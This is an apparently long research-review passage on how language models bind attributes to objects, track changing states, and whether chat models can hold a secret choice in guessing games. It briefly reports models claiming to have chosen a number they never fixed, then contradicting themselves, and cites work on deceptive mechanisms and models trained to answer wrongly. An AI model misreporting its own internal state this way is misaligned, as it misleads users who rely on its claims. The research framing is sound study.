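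The second step depends on finding the part of a vector that carries the binding. The researchers started with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru. They moved the binding vectors of the two people to the midpoint between them and did the same for the two countries, which should leave the model guessing who lives where. Then they looked for changes that would restore the right answer. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the average probability of the right answer after a change *x* to the people's vectors and a change *y* to the countries', the matrix of second derivatives

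H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*(*x*, *y*)

shows which directions in a person's vector match which directions in a country's. They kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. Swapping this part of the vectors between two people swapped their countries in the model's answers. It worked for a third person too, although the researchers had calculated the matrix from texts about only two.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts that followed a fixed template, then tested them on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each person directly. The table shows the share of texts for which all six statements were right, followed by the average overlap with the correct statements. The overlap is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either.

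| Texts | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97%, 0.99 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Stories | 55%, 0.90 | 93%, 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26%, 0.78 | 40%, 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98%, 0.99 | 7%, 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55%, 0.90 | 4%, 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24%, 0.76 | 6%, 0.51 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer them wrongly | 9%, 0.68 | 0%, 0.00 |

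The probes transfer fairly well to stories and Spanish, considering that they were trained only on English templates. They rarely get a whole Spanish story right, but most individual statements are correct. Some errors come from failing to recognise a word, especially a food, and are not evidence about binding. The binding directions are essential. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the overlap on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the same score as attributing all six facts to one person, which gets three of them right.

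The lower rows of the table show that the activations can contain the right information while the model gives wrong answers. When the text began with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers became much worse, but the decoded statements hardly changed. Training the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts affected the probes, though far less than it affected the answers.

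However, a model needs some information about the right answer if it is following an instruction to give the opposite one or has learned to avoid right answers. It is therefore not very surprising that the information was still there in these two experiments. The study's test of gender bias looked at errors that are more like ordinary mistakes. The texts specified the gender of two people with different occupations, sometimes against the stereotype. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the probes were much less biased. Feng and colleagues suggest that bias affects the model both when it ties a gender to a person and when it answers.

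Dai and colleagues used the grid to decode who was male and who was female in the same kind of text. They were right 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it did not. They report that this is more accurate than the method based on second derivatives. Some of the bias in the earlier probes' results may therefore have come from the probes, although the two groups also analysed different models.

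Unlike the grid, propositional probes determine the relation from the type of word, so they always treat a country as the place where someone lives. This would not work for the boot, which has a different relation to each of four countries. The probes also did not reliably distinguish the second person from the third in texts about three people, even though swapping those two people's binding information worked.

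The statements look like the record Karttunen wanted his text-reading device to keep, but the researchers' program assembles them. The model provides the words and enough information to pair them. The probes do not show whether the model ever brings Greg's country, occupation and favourite food together in its own computation.

### Attributes on the wrong object in images

In text, "red" and "blue" have separate positions, so a model can leave them there until it needs them. Images do not come divided into words, and some models compress a whole scene into one vector. CLIP, for example, turns images and captions into vectors so that it can match them. If such a vector were simply the sum of its parts, a red car beside a blue van would be indistinguishable from a blue car beside a red van:

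red + car + blue + van = blue + car + red + van

A model can avoid this by first combining the features of each object in some other way, such as multiplication, and then adding up the objects:

red × car + blue × van ≠ blue × car + red × van

*How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that CLIP's vectors are sums of representations of whole objects. A probe can recover the objects from the vector of either an image or a caption, yet CLIP is poor at matching an image to the caption with the right combination of colours and shapes. The paper attributes this to CLIP essentially memorising each combination separately, in ways that are incompatible between its image and text encoders. Smaller models trained from scratch on carefully designed data learned a simple rule similar to multiplication and recognised combinations they had never seen, so other models need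 not share CLIP's failure.

Models that answer questions about images also attach attributes to the wrong object. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on 524 images, each with at least one group of three to six similar things, such as cars, cups or people. A typical question was "What color is the leftmost car?" The researchers count a wrong answer as *misbinding* if it is the colour of another car in the group, and as a different kind of error if none of the cars has that colour.

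Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 80.1% of the questions correctly and made misbinding errors on 5.8%. Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 81.5% correctly and made misbinding errors on 9.3%. Five smaller open models made these errors more often, on 19.8% of questions on average. LLaVA-1.5 had the most, on 34.0% of questions, and they accounted for about three quarters of its wrong answers. In six of the seven models, misbinding was more common than naming an attribute or position that matched nothing in the group.

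Between 77% and 85% of the misbound answers came from an object next to the right one. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. However, most of the groups had only three members, so when the right object was in the middle, both of the others were its neighbours. If every wrong answer came from a randomly chosen other object in the group, about 60% would still come from a neighbour, so only the excess over 60% needs an explanation.

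One possible explanation is that models use location to tell objects apart. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models use an object's position in the image as an index, regardless of what the object looks like, and that separate attention heads then retrieve its features. Language models use a pair's place in a list in a similar way. Two cars parked side by side would have similar indices, so a model with an imprecise index would most often retrieve the neighbouring car's features by mistake.

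A model can reduce the competition by processing one object at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) notes that human vision relies on such serial processing, and suggests that the binding problem may explain why vision-language models do badly at simple tasks such as counting. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studied Molmo 7B, which outputs the coordinates of objects as it searches an image. In one layer, a set of "search heads" controls which object the model attends to next. Similar heads appear in Qwen2.5-VL, and disabling the search heads made performance on the task much worse.

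However, serial processing helps only some models. Xu and colleagues found this both when they showed models only the part of the image containing the object in question and when they had models list every object with its attribute before answering.

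## What happens inside the model when an object changes

Suppose a model processes "Ann owns a red car" and then "Ann repaints her car green". In most current models, the activations at the words of the first sentence can no longer change when the model processes the second. The model could still arrive at "green" in two ways.

- It could *store* the new state. On reading the third sentence, it works out what the car is like now and writes the result at a later position, such as the full stop. A question about the car then only requires looking it up.
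- It could assemble the state *on demand*. The first sentence still says red, the third says that Ann repainted the car green, and the model combines the two only when a question arrives.

Both methods give the same answer, so researchers have to look for the new state before anyone asks about it. Repainting is a poor test because the third sentence contains the word "green", and a probe would find it there either way. A better test is a change whose result isn't stated in the text. For example, if a box holds a clock and a jar and somebody removes the jar, a reader has to infer that the box now holds only a clock.

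### The first attempt to read changing states

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of objects' current states in two models, T5 and BART. One set of texts, called Alchemy, described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games in which a player opens doors and picks things up. The researchers trained linear probes to read each object's final state from the vectors at the words that mentioned it. For a beaker, they used the words describing its initial contents. The vectors at these words can reflect later instructions because the part of T5 and BART that reads the input attends in both directions.

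The probe on T5 gave the right final contents for 75.5% of the beakers, but it got every beaker in a text right only 14.3% of the time. In TextWorld, it was correct for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects. The information about a beaker was mostly at the words describing it, especially the colour word. A probe that read the words describing a different beaker did little better than always guessing the most common contents.

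Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the vectors. They took two texts with the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They then copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first text. If the vectors held the beakers' current states, T5 should continue as if both beakers were empty. With the mixed vectors, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

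Kim and Schuster showed why these results do not establish that the models tracked anything. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers the probe examined were in their original state. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, usually after an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which itself indicates that the beaker is empty. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these two easy groups together, but 3.1% of the time on the remaining 12.4% of cases.

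The TextWorld score has a similar weakness. Some facts were the same in every game, such as the chest drawer being in the bedroom. A program that ignored the text and gave the most common answer from the training games scored 88.5%. The only action in the editing experiment was draining, so the copied vectors may have contained just a trace of the word "drain", not a computed state.

The 3.1% does not show that the models failed to track the beakers either. In one of Kim and Schuster's examples, a beaker with one unit of green liquid receives three units of red, and the right answer after mixing is four units of brown. A model could keep track of which liquids went where and still fail to add the amounts or predict the resulting colour. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested a model on Alchemy using its predictions instead of probes, and reports results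 contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas.

### Looking for a running record of the boxes

Tang and colleagues revisited the question using the boxes task, which avoids arithmetic and words like "drain". They mainly studied CodeLlama 13B and repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 70B. Their texts end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and they trained probes on the vector at the last word.

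One set of probes tested for the *global state*, meaning the location of every object in the text, by classifying each object as in one of the seven boxes or "not present". The other set tested for the *local state*, meaning whether each object was in the box named in the question. The researchers focused on objects that the text had mentioned, since unmentioned objects are easy to classify as absent. For mentioned objects, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy in every layer (chance is about 12%), while the local probes reached nearly 90% (chance is about 50%). Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the vector contained information about which objects had appeared but little about which box each was in.

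The gap looks larger than it is, because choosing among eight answers is harder than choosing between two. The 90% figure also overstates how well the probes work, because most objects are not in the box in question. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually in it.

However, the model might store a record somewhere other than the last word. For example, it might update Box 1 at the end of "Put the watch into Box 1" and leave the result there. Tang's group tested this with probes at the box number in each operation. In CodeLlama, the probes found 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were in it. This is evidence against a stored record, but weaker evidence than the main result, because the group trained these probes only on the last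 layer and could have missed a record in a middle layer.

Tang and colleagues found no sign that either model processes the events in order, layer by layer, after the question is asked. If a model did this, and Box 1 started with a peach, gained a watch and then lost the peach, probes should find "peach" in an early layer, "peach and watch" in a later one and "watch" later still. Instead, earlier states were readable in about the same layers as the final state, only less accurately, which is what one would expect if the model gathers all the relevant events at once.

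### Putting something in

To see how the model gathers them, Tang's group traced which attention heads affected the answer after an object went into a box. In a text that says "Put the watch into Box 1", the information passes through four groups of heads:

1. At the box number in that sentence, heads in early layers record the watch's place in the order of objects.
2. At the box number in the question, heads in middle layers attend back to the earlier "1" and copy this place.
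3. At the last word of the question, other heads in middle layers copy the place from the box number.
4. Heads in later layers use the place to attend to "watch" and raise its score.

The model uses the same four steps to find the peach, which was in Box 1 from the start. Many of the same heads carry out the last two steps for both objects, while mostly different heads do similar work in the first two. So when the watch goes in, the model adds a second binding to Box 1 rather than revising a record of the box, and it has to find both bindings to answer the question.

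When something was added to a box that already held an object, CodeLlama often listed only part of the contents. In texts with a single addition, the first object it named was right 91% of the time, but it listed the complete contents only 19% of the time. It usually gave either what was in the box at the start or what was added later. Wentworth's picture of loose pieces predicts this kind of failure, since each piece was correct but the model did not combine them.

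### Taking something out

Removal is harder to study, because success means the model does not name an object. Tang and colleagues compared texts that differed only in whether they included a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence made "jar" less likely relative to the other objects. The effect was strongest in questions about Box 2, but it also appeared in questions about boxes that the removal did not involve.

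The researchers then trained probes to tell whether an object was in a given box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could read a signal for removal, which the researchers call a *remove tag*, at both the word "jar" and the box number in the removal sentence. When the researchers erased the tag at "jar" in an early layer, the model listed the jar again. When they erased it at the box number, the answer did not change, even though the probes could read the tag more accurately there. The model therefore uses a tag that is attached to the jar and does not depend on the box, so the tag suppresses "jar" everywhere.

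In the original boxes task this rule never causes an error, because no two objects in a text have the same name and nobody removes an object from a box it is not in. Tang's group wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the rule should fail:

| What happens | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Somebody is told to remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | hat |
| There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. Somebody removes the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | jar, pill |
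| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Somebody removes the peach, then puts it in Box 0. | Box 0 | apple, peach |

A model that suppresses the removed object everywhere would leave out the hat, the second pill and the peach. The next table shows how often each model left out the object, and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer restored it.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama 13B | Left out, Llama 70B | Restored, CodeLlama 13B | Restored, Llama 70B |
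|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with one name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The analysis of activations impressively predicted mistakes that the usual test had missed, but the three situations are not equally good evidence. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that does not contain one is strange, and a reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong and that the hat is gone. The two pills are a clearer case because they are separate objects in separate boxes. A model that loses track of one when somebody removes the other has confused an object with its name.

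In the third situation, erasing the tag helped CodeLlama less, probably because the model also has to work out that the peach went back after it came out. Llama almost never made this mistake, so its 50% is based on only a few texts.

If repainting worked like removal, "Ann repaints her car green" would suppress "red" in answers about other objects too, and a model might fail to say that Bob's bicycle is red. This is a prediction, because Tang's group did not test colours.

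The researchers gave the models no solved examples, and the models did the task badly. When one operation had affected a box, Llama gave the exact contents 28.8% of the time, compared with 91.3% after it saw two solved examples. Some of the effects of removal in CodeLlama also changed when it saw examples, so models may use a better method when they perform well, and this account may not extend to that method. Tang and colleagues also could not find the heads that read the tag, so their explanation of removal is incomplete.

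### Swapping two things

An instruction to swap the items in two boxes changes what both boxes contain without naming either item. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The texts then include an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

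They compared the same two hypotheses. A model that stores the new state would bind the sock to Box R as soon as it reads about the swap. A model that works on demand would leave the original bindings alone and apply the swap to the binding ID when the question arrives. If the swap involves the pairs with IDs *i* and *j*, a question about the box with ID *k* leads to a new ID:

ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

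Box R has ID 0 and Box S has ID 1, so ρ(0) = 1 and the model retrieves the object with ID 1, the sock, for Box R. Box T has ID 2, and ρ(2) = 2, so it still contains the toy. Similarly, if Ann and Bob traded vehicles, the model would use ID 1 to retrieve the van when asked about Ann.

Activation patching in Gemma 2 9B supported the second hypothesis. Information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the end of the question. Under the first hypothesis, it should have passed through an updated representation of Box R. Information about the boxes did pass through the sentence about the swap. Patching the full stop after that sentence affected mainly the answer about the box in question, while patching the last position before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The model therefore seems to store the fact that a swap took place and compute its effects later.

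Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads that do this and found 38, out of the model's 672, that could do most of the task alone. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the model still preferred the right object in 89% of texts, compared with 100% for the full model. With random sets of 38 heads, it was right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three objects.

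One group of these heads acts as a pointer, carrying the location of the answer rather than the name of the object. To show this, the researchers used a second text that listed Box S before Box R, which put the answer in the first pair instead of the second. They copied only the heads' attention pattern, without the content, from this text into the original. If the heads select a location, the model should then favour the rabbit, which is the object in the first pair of the original text. The rabbit's score rose by 6.79. In a control that changed the objects but kept their order, the score of the new object, an egg, rose by only 0.26.

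Small circuits also accounted for most of the behavior in a larger Gemma model and in two Llama models, though the circuits were not identical. In the Gemma models, the pointer seems to compare an ID in the question with IDs stored in the text, and changing both together largely cancelled the effect of changing either one. In the Llama models, the effects did not cancel, and the IDs stored in the text mattered more.

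A swap therefore seems to work better than a removal. It acts on IDs that belong to particular boxes, so it should not affect other boxes, even if they contain objects with the same names. Oh and Demberg did not test this, and their texts are very simple, with one-word objects and a single relevant swap.

With two relevant swaps, the model would have to apply them in the right order, so gathering both at once is not enough. If Box R swaps contents with Box S, and then Box S swaps with Box T, Box R ends up with the sock that started in Box S. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, Box R ends up with the toy that started in Box T.

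### Models that learn to combine changes

Transformers can learn to do this. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and required them to give the arrangement after every step. The models used neither of the simplest methods, which would be to apply the changes one at a time or to combine them all in a few layers regardless of their number. Many of them worked by doubling:

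1. The first layer combines each rearrangement with the one before it, so each position covers two.
2. The second layer combines neighbouring pairs, so each position covers four.
3. The third layer covers eight, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2⁷ is 128.

This works because grouping does not affect the result of a series of rearrangements, as long as their order stays the same. The evidence came from patching and probes. At deeper layers, longer stretches at the start of the sequence stopped affecting the answer, and probes could read the correct arrangement for longer sequences, with the length growing roughly exponentially with depth.

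Other models first computed, in early layers, whether the overall rearrangement was equivalent to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. They then used something like doubling to identify the correct one among those left. These models generally did worse on long sequences than models that used doubling alone. The order of the training examples could be enough to determine which method a model learned. Both kinds of model were perfect up to about the length they had trained on and failed abruptly beyond it.

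Tang and colleagues saw no such build-up across layers in CodeLlama or Llama. They suggest this is because the texts about boxes name the objects that move, so a model can find the relevant words without combining the changes. Li, Guo and Andreas also trained their models very differently. Their models had to give the complete arrangement after every step, while a model that learns from ordinary text rarely has to state where everything is. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the doubling method for situations described in ordinary language.

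Even the models that learned doubling did not keep a record of the arrangement and update it after each change. An intermediate layer held the combined effect of a run of changes, not the arrangement at that moment, and each position had to compute its result again starting from the first layer. If the model completes the arrangement after step 49 in layer 7, attention can deliver it to step 50 only in layer 8, and to step 51 only in layer 9. A model that updated a record this way would run out of layers after a few dozen steps.

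### The limit that depth sets

The number of layers therefore limits how many changes a transformer can combine before it writes anything. Each extra layer doubles this limit, so it is high, but a long enough sequence of changes will still exceed it.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects for inputs of every length. With realistic numerical precision, such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Tracking the five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, and the known methods for these problems need a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This argument assumes that the two classes differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies the argument to chess and to tracking the values of variables through a program. With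 only three objects, a fixed number of layers can find the final order by a kind of counting.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found the same limit in S4 and Mamba, two designs that were supposed to avoid it. These models process a text in order and carry a summary forward, but on a hard rearrangement task they needed more layers for longer sequences, as transformers do.

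In practice, models can fail long before the theory requires it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) trained a transformer on up to 16 rearrangements of five objects. Even with eight times the usual training, it was reliable only up to six rearrangements, and from 12 on its accuracy was no better than chance. Li, Guo and Andreas's models could track about 100 rearrangements, so how a model is trained matters as well as its depth. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) points out that the proof concerns texts of unlimited length, so it cannot explain a model's mistake on a particular short text.

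Much also depends on the kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels of difficulty. This report adds the examples from the story.

| Kind of change | In a program | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| A value set once | let x = 4 | Ann's car is red and stays red |
| A value replaced by a new one | x = 2 | Ann repaints her car green |
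| A value that depends on its old value | x = x + 5 | Ann drives the car another five miles |
| Values exchanged between objects | (x, y) = (y, x) | Ann and Bob trade vehicles |

To find an object's current colour, a model needs only the last repainting. To find the mileage, it needs every trip, in any order. To follow repeated trades among five or more people, it needs every trade in the right order. The same paper tested current Gemini, Claude and GPT models on the four levels. They did well on the first two, got much worse on the other two as sequences became longer, and scored close to zero on the hardest problems.

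*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers do as well as they do because they can re-examine the whole text, so they can often look up a passage instead of keeping track of a state. This fits the evidence that models assemble an object's state when it is needed. Looking up a passage is enough to find the colour of Ann's car, but it fails when no passage contains the answer.

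### Writing the state down

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which is called *chain of thought*. Suppose it writes "After the first swap, Box R contains the sock, Box S the rabbit and Box T the toy". These words become part of the text, so the result of the deepest layer is available to the lowest layer at the next position. For the second swap, the model only has to apply one change to a state it can read. The number of steps it can take in sequence then depends on how much it writes rather than on how many layers it has.

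*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that chain-of-thought helps transformers track states, and identified a set of components responsible for the tracking. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, probes at the box number were less accurate at reading what had happened to an object when the operation came later in the text. This suggests a further benefit of writing down each new state, which breaks the task into shorter stretches over which the model may keep this information more easily. Asking for more of the state can also help. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 was more accurate when it listed the contents of all seven boxes than when it gave the contents of one.

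Writing out the state after each change makes the text longer, and one model in the LEAPS tests ran out of space this way. Errors also accumulate. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Occasional reminders of the state may not be enough. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* presented rearrangements as computer code that sometimes printed the current values, and transformers still failed.

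Another solution is to build the record into the network. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, keeps a table of numbers that it updates at each token. In the experiments on the four kinds of change, models with such components learned the first three from short sequences and then handled much longer ones. Transformers with the same training did not manage this, even for values that are set once.

### Whether a state assembled on demand is a model of the object

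In the language models whose internals researchers have studied, the evidence favours the view that the model works out a box's contents when asked, at least for short texts about boxes. Before the question, these models hold the descriptions, the operations and some information about swaps and removals. They therefore do not have a model of the box on Marcus's definition, which requires stable records that the system updates.

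This definition is demanding. Kim and Schuster point out that people could not keep seven boxes in mind either, and that a fair comparison would let them reread the description after hearing the question. They had no trouble with the task when they could reread. Someone who works this way has no updated record of Box 6 until asked about it, yet nobody would say that they had failed to understand that Box 6 is a particular box with particular contents. Kamp's basic procedure does not revise old conditions either.

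It matters more whether the process that assembles the state deals with objects or only with words. It seems to deal with objects when they are swapped, since the model follows an ID from one box to another and retrieves whatever is there. It often does not when an object is removed, since taking a pill out of one box can make a different pill disappear from another box in the model's state. The same model can therefore keep similar objects apart, which is the first of the six requirements, for one kind of change but not for another.

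Even with better removal, on-demand assembly would make it harder to answer questions about many objects at once. Tang's probes recovered the contents of the box in question but very little about where everything else was. To answer "Is anything in the story still red?", the model would have to assemble the state of every vehicle at once, in the same number of layers that it normally uses for one. A model with stored records would only need to look through them. None of these experiments included a question of that kind.

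## Objects a model is asked to imagine and keep in mind

The objects in these experiments were all described in the text, so the model could look back at the descriptions. It can't do that when asked, "Think of a car, but don't tell me which. Is it red?" A person would picture a particular car and check its colour. The person has then made a *commitment* to one object that nobody has mentioned, and that object determines every later answer. A model can do the same only if it can keep the object somewhere other than the text, in a persistent record of the kind Marcus demands.

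### A range of candidates

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chat model answering the questions makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, without having chosen an object. They describe the objects that fit all the answers so far as existing "in superposition", a term from quantum physics. Each answer rules some out, and the model names one only when the other player gives up and asks.

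They support this with a simple test. A program usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and many chat products let a user regenerate the last reply. Suppose the model has said that its object is a vehicle and isn't red, then reveals a blue van. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may reveal a green car, which fits the earlier answers equally well. If it had chosen the van at the start, it should name the van again.

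Shanahan and colleagues intend the idea to describe the model's behaviour, and don't claim that the candidates are represented inside the model. They note that the problem is easy to fix, for example by letting the model record its object in a monologue hidden from the user.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the regeneration argument more precise. If nothing random happens before the final question, every run of the game reaches that question in exactly the same state, so any difference in the answers must arise during the final reply. He showed two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options. This is also evidence that the models did not always choose the same option, because their answers would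 then have strongly favoured it.

### Ten answers that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Each conversation began with a request to think of a whole number from one to ten and a reply, written by the researchers, saying that the model had done so. They then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" in 200 separate copies of the conversation, and did the same for each number up to 10.

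An honest player who has chosen a number would say yes to exactly one of the ten questions. The player may choose 7 far more often than 2, but the ten rates of "yes" must still add up to one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

For seven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sum was zero because they never answered yes. Another four had sums below 0.05. Only three came close to one: Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B with 1.195. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess was to be right, which makes "no" the safer answer because any single guess is probably wrong. The models answered yes most often to 7, which is also a popular choice among people.

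A sum near one doesn't show that a model chose a number, since a model that answered yes to each of ten numbers 10% of the time would also get a sum of one. The GPT-4o result looks like a coincidence of this kind. When the researchers changed the range, GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 for one to three, 2.03 for one to nine, and 0.08 for one to twenty.

### Up to 250 questions about one imagined object

In a second game, Huang's group told a model to imagine an object and then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or shorter than a pencil. The questions covered volume, length, weight, density and hardness. The model failed a trial as soon as two of its answers contradicted each other, for example if it said the object was larger than a car and smaller than a football. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 trials, most often after 20 to 30 questions.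 GPT-4o passed 27 of 200.

The researchers take this as evidence that the models had no object in mind and had to check each new answer against all the old ones. But their control experiment makes this conclusion doubtful. When every question named the object GPT-4o was considering, it still failed 158 trials, compared with 173 without the reminder. If the main problem had been remembering the object, the reminder should have removed most of the failures. Giving GPT-4o the correct order of the comparison objects instead increased the failures to 194, and giving it both the reminder and the order reduced them to 145.

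Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, probably mistakes in the comparisons. The test is also so strict that a player who got only 0.6% of questions wrong would fail nearly four in five trials. The number game is better evidence, because a player who has a number in mind can answer "Is it 7?" without knowing facts such as the density of copper.

The group's third task asked models to think of four numbers and then duplicate, move and discard some of them until two identical numbers remained. Without written reasoning, the best model got this right in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, was always right, although its sum in the number game was only 0.64. It could succeed without choosing any numbers at the start, because it was asked for the final numbers only after all the instructions and could then pick any four and work through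 the steps.

### Why the visible conversation is not enough

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that an ordinary chat model can't keep a secret of this kind, however capable it is. Their theorem concerns any system whose reply depends only on the conversation that both sides can see:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, xₜ is the new question, and the reply yₜ is drawn from probabilities π that depend only on those two. The theorem is that such a system can't guarantee both that its answers always fit one fixed secret and that the conversation doesn't determine the secret.

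Suppose a model has to choose secretly between Ann's green car and Bob's blue van, and the first question is "Is it green?"

1. If the secret is the car, the right answer is yes. If it is the van, the right answer is no.
2. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model says yes with the same probability, *p*, in both.
3. To be certain of answering correctly, *p* would have to be 1 for the car and 0 for the van, which is impossible.

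The model could avoid this by writing down which vehicle it chose, but that would give the secret away.

The proof assumes that either vehicle could be the secret after the same conversation. A model that always chose the car in response to this request would answer correctly every time, and a player who didn't know this would still have to guess. Baldelli's group found that models do favour certain secrets. In Hangman, where one player chooses a word and the other guesses its letters, GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B "python". The theorem therefore rules out a free choice that the system never stores, but it allows a fixed choice that the model can work out again each time.

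To see what models do in practice, the researchers played four turns of Hangman and then copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked about five words that fitted the letters so far, including the one it had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and no other. They also ran a medical version in which the model secretly chose an illness and answered questions about symptoms. Four models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families passed between 2% and 12% of the Hangman games and between 2% and 26% of the medical ones. They failed in different ways. For example, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman but tended to deny every illness in the medical game.

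### Where a chat system could keep a secret

A chat system might store a chosen object between replies in several places. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) goes through these places for a game in which the model has to keep a number secret.

| Place | Whether it can hold the secret |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, which it learned in training | No. All users share them, and they don't change during a conversation. |
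| The visible conversation | Only by revealing the secret |
| Cached activations | Not a random choice that the model never wrote down |
| Private reasoning | Yes, if the system keeps it and the model wrote the secret there |
| Memory features that store facts about a user | Poorly. They aren't designed for this, and users can read them. |

A chat system gives the model the whole conversation again at every turn. To save time, it may cache the activations it has already computed for earlier tokens. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that these activations depend only on the tokens and the weights, and conclude that a number the model chose without writing it would leave no trace, which is slightly too strong. A model could compute "7" from the request and hold it in the activations at the word "DONE", where later attention heads could read it. Every run with the same text would then contain the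 same 7. The cache can't hold the result of a random choice that never became a token, because randomness enters only when the program picks a token.

The most natural place for a model to keep a secret is its private reasoning, but many systems delete that reasoning after each reply. Baldelli and colleagues saw this happen in November 2025, when they played Hangman with Gemini 3 and read the summaries of its reasoning. In the first turn the model chose the word "galaxy". The system didn't keep that choice, so when they asked whether the word contained an A, the model's new reasoning gave the word as "jungle", and it answered no. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it, so by late 2026 whether the secret is kept depends on the product.

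### Bulls-and-Cows

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied the game Bulls-and-Cows. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. If the number is 12345, a guess of 12385 scores +4, and 45987 scores −2. There are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a computer to check after every answer which ones remain.

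With an honest host, the answers quickly narrow the possibilities. In simulated games, typically 3,864 numbers remained after one guess, 542 after two, about 54 after three, five after four and one after five. To stay consistent, a host without a number must give answers that fit at least one remaining number. A simulated host that gave plausible answers but ignored its earlier ones had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 79% after five and 100% by the seventh. A host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

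On 26 November 2026 they played five games with ChatGPT Voice. A program chose each guess at random from the numbers that fitted all of ChatGPT's answers so far. ChatGPT claimed at the start of every game to have picked a number, but it contradicted itself in all five.

| Game | Turn of first contradiction | Numbers still possible before it | Number ChatGPT named at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12450, which contradicts all 8 of its answers |
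| 2 | 5 | 2 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
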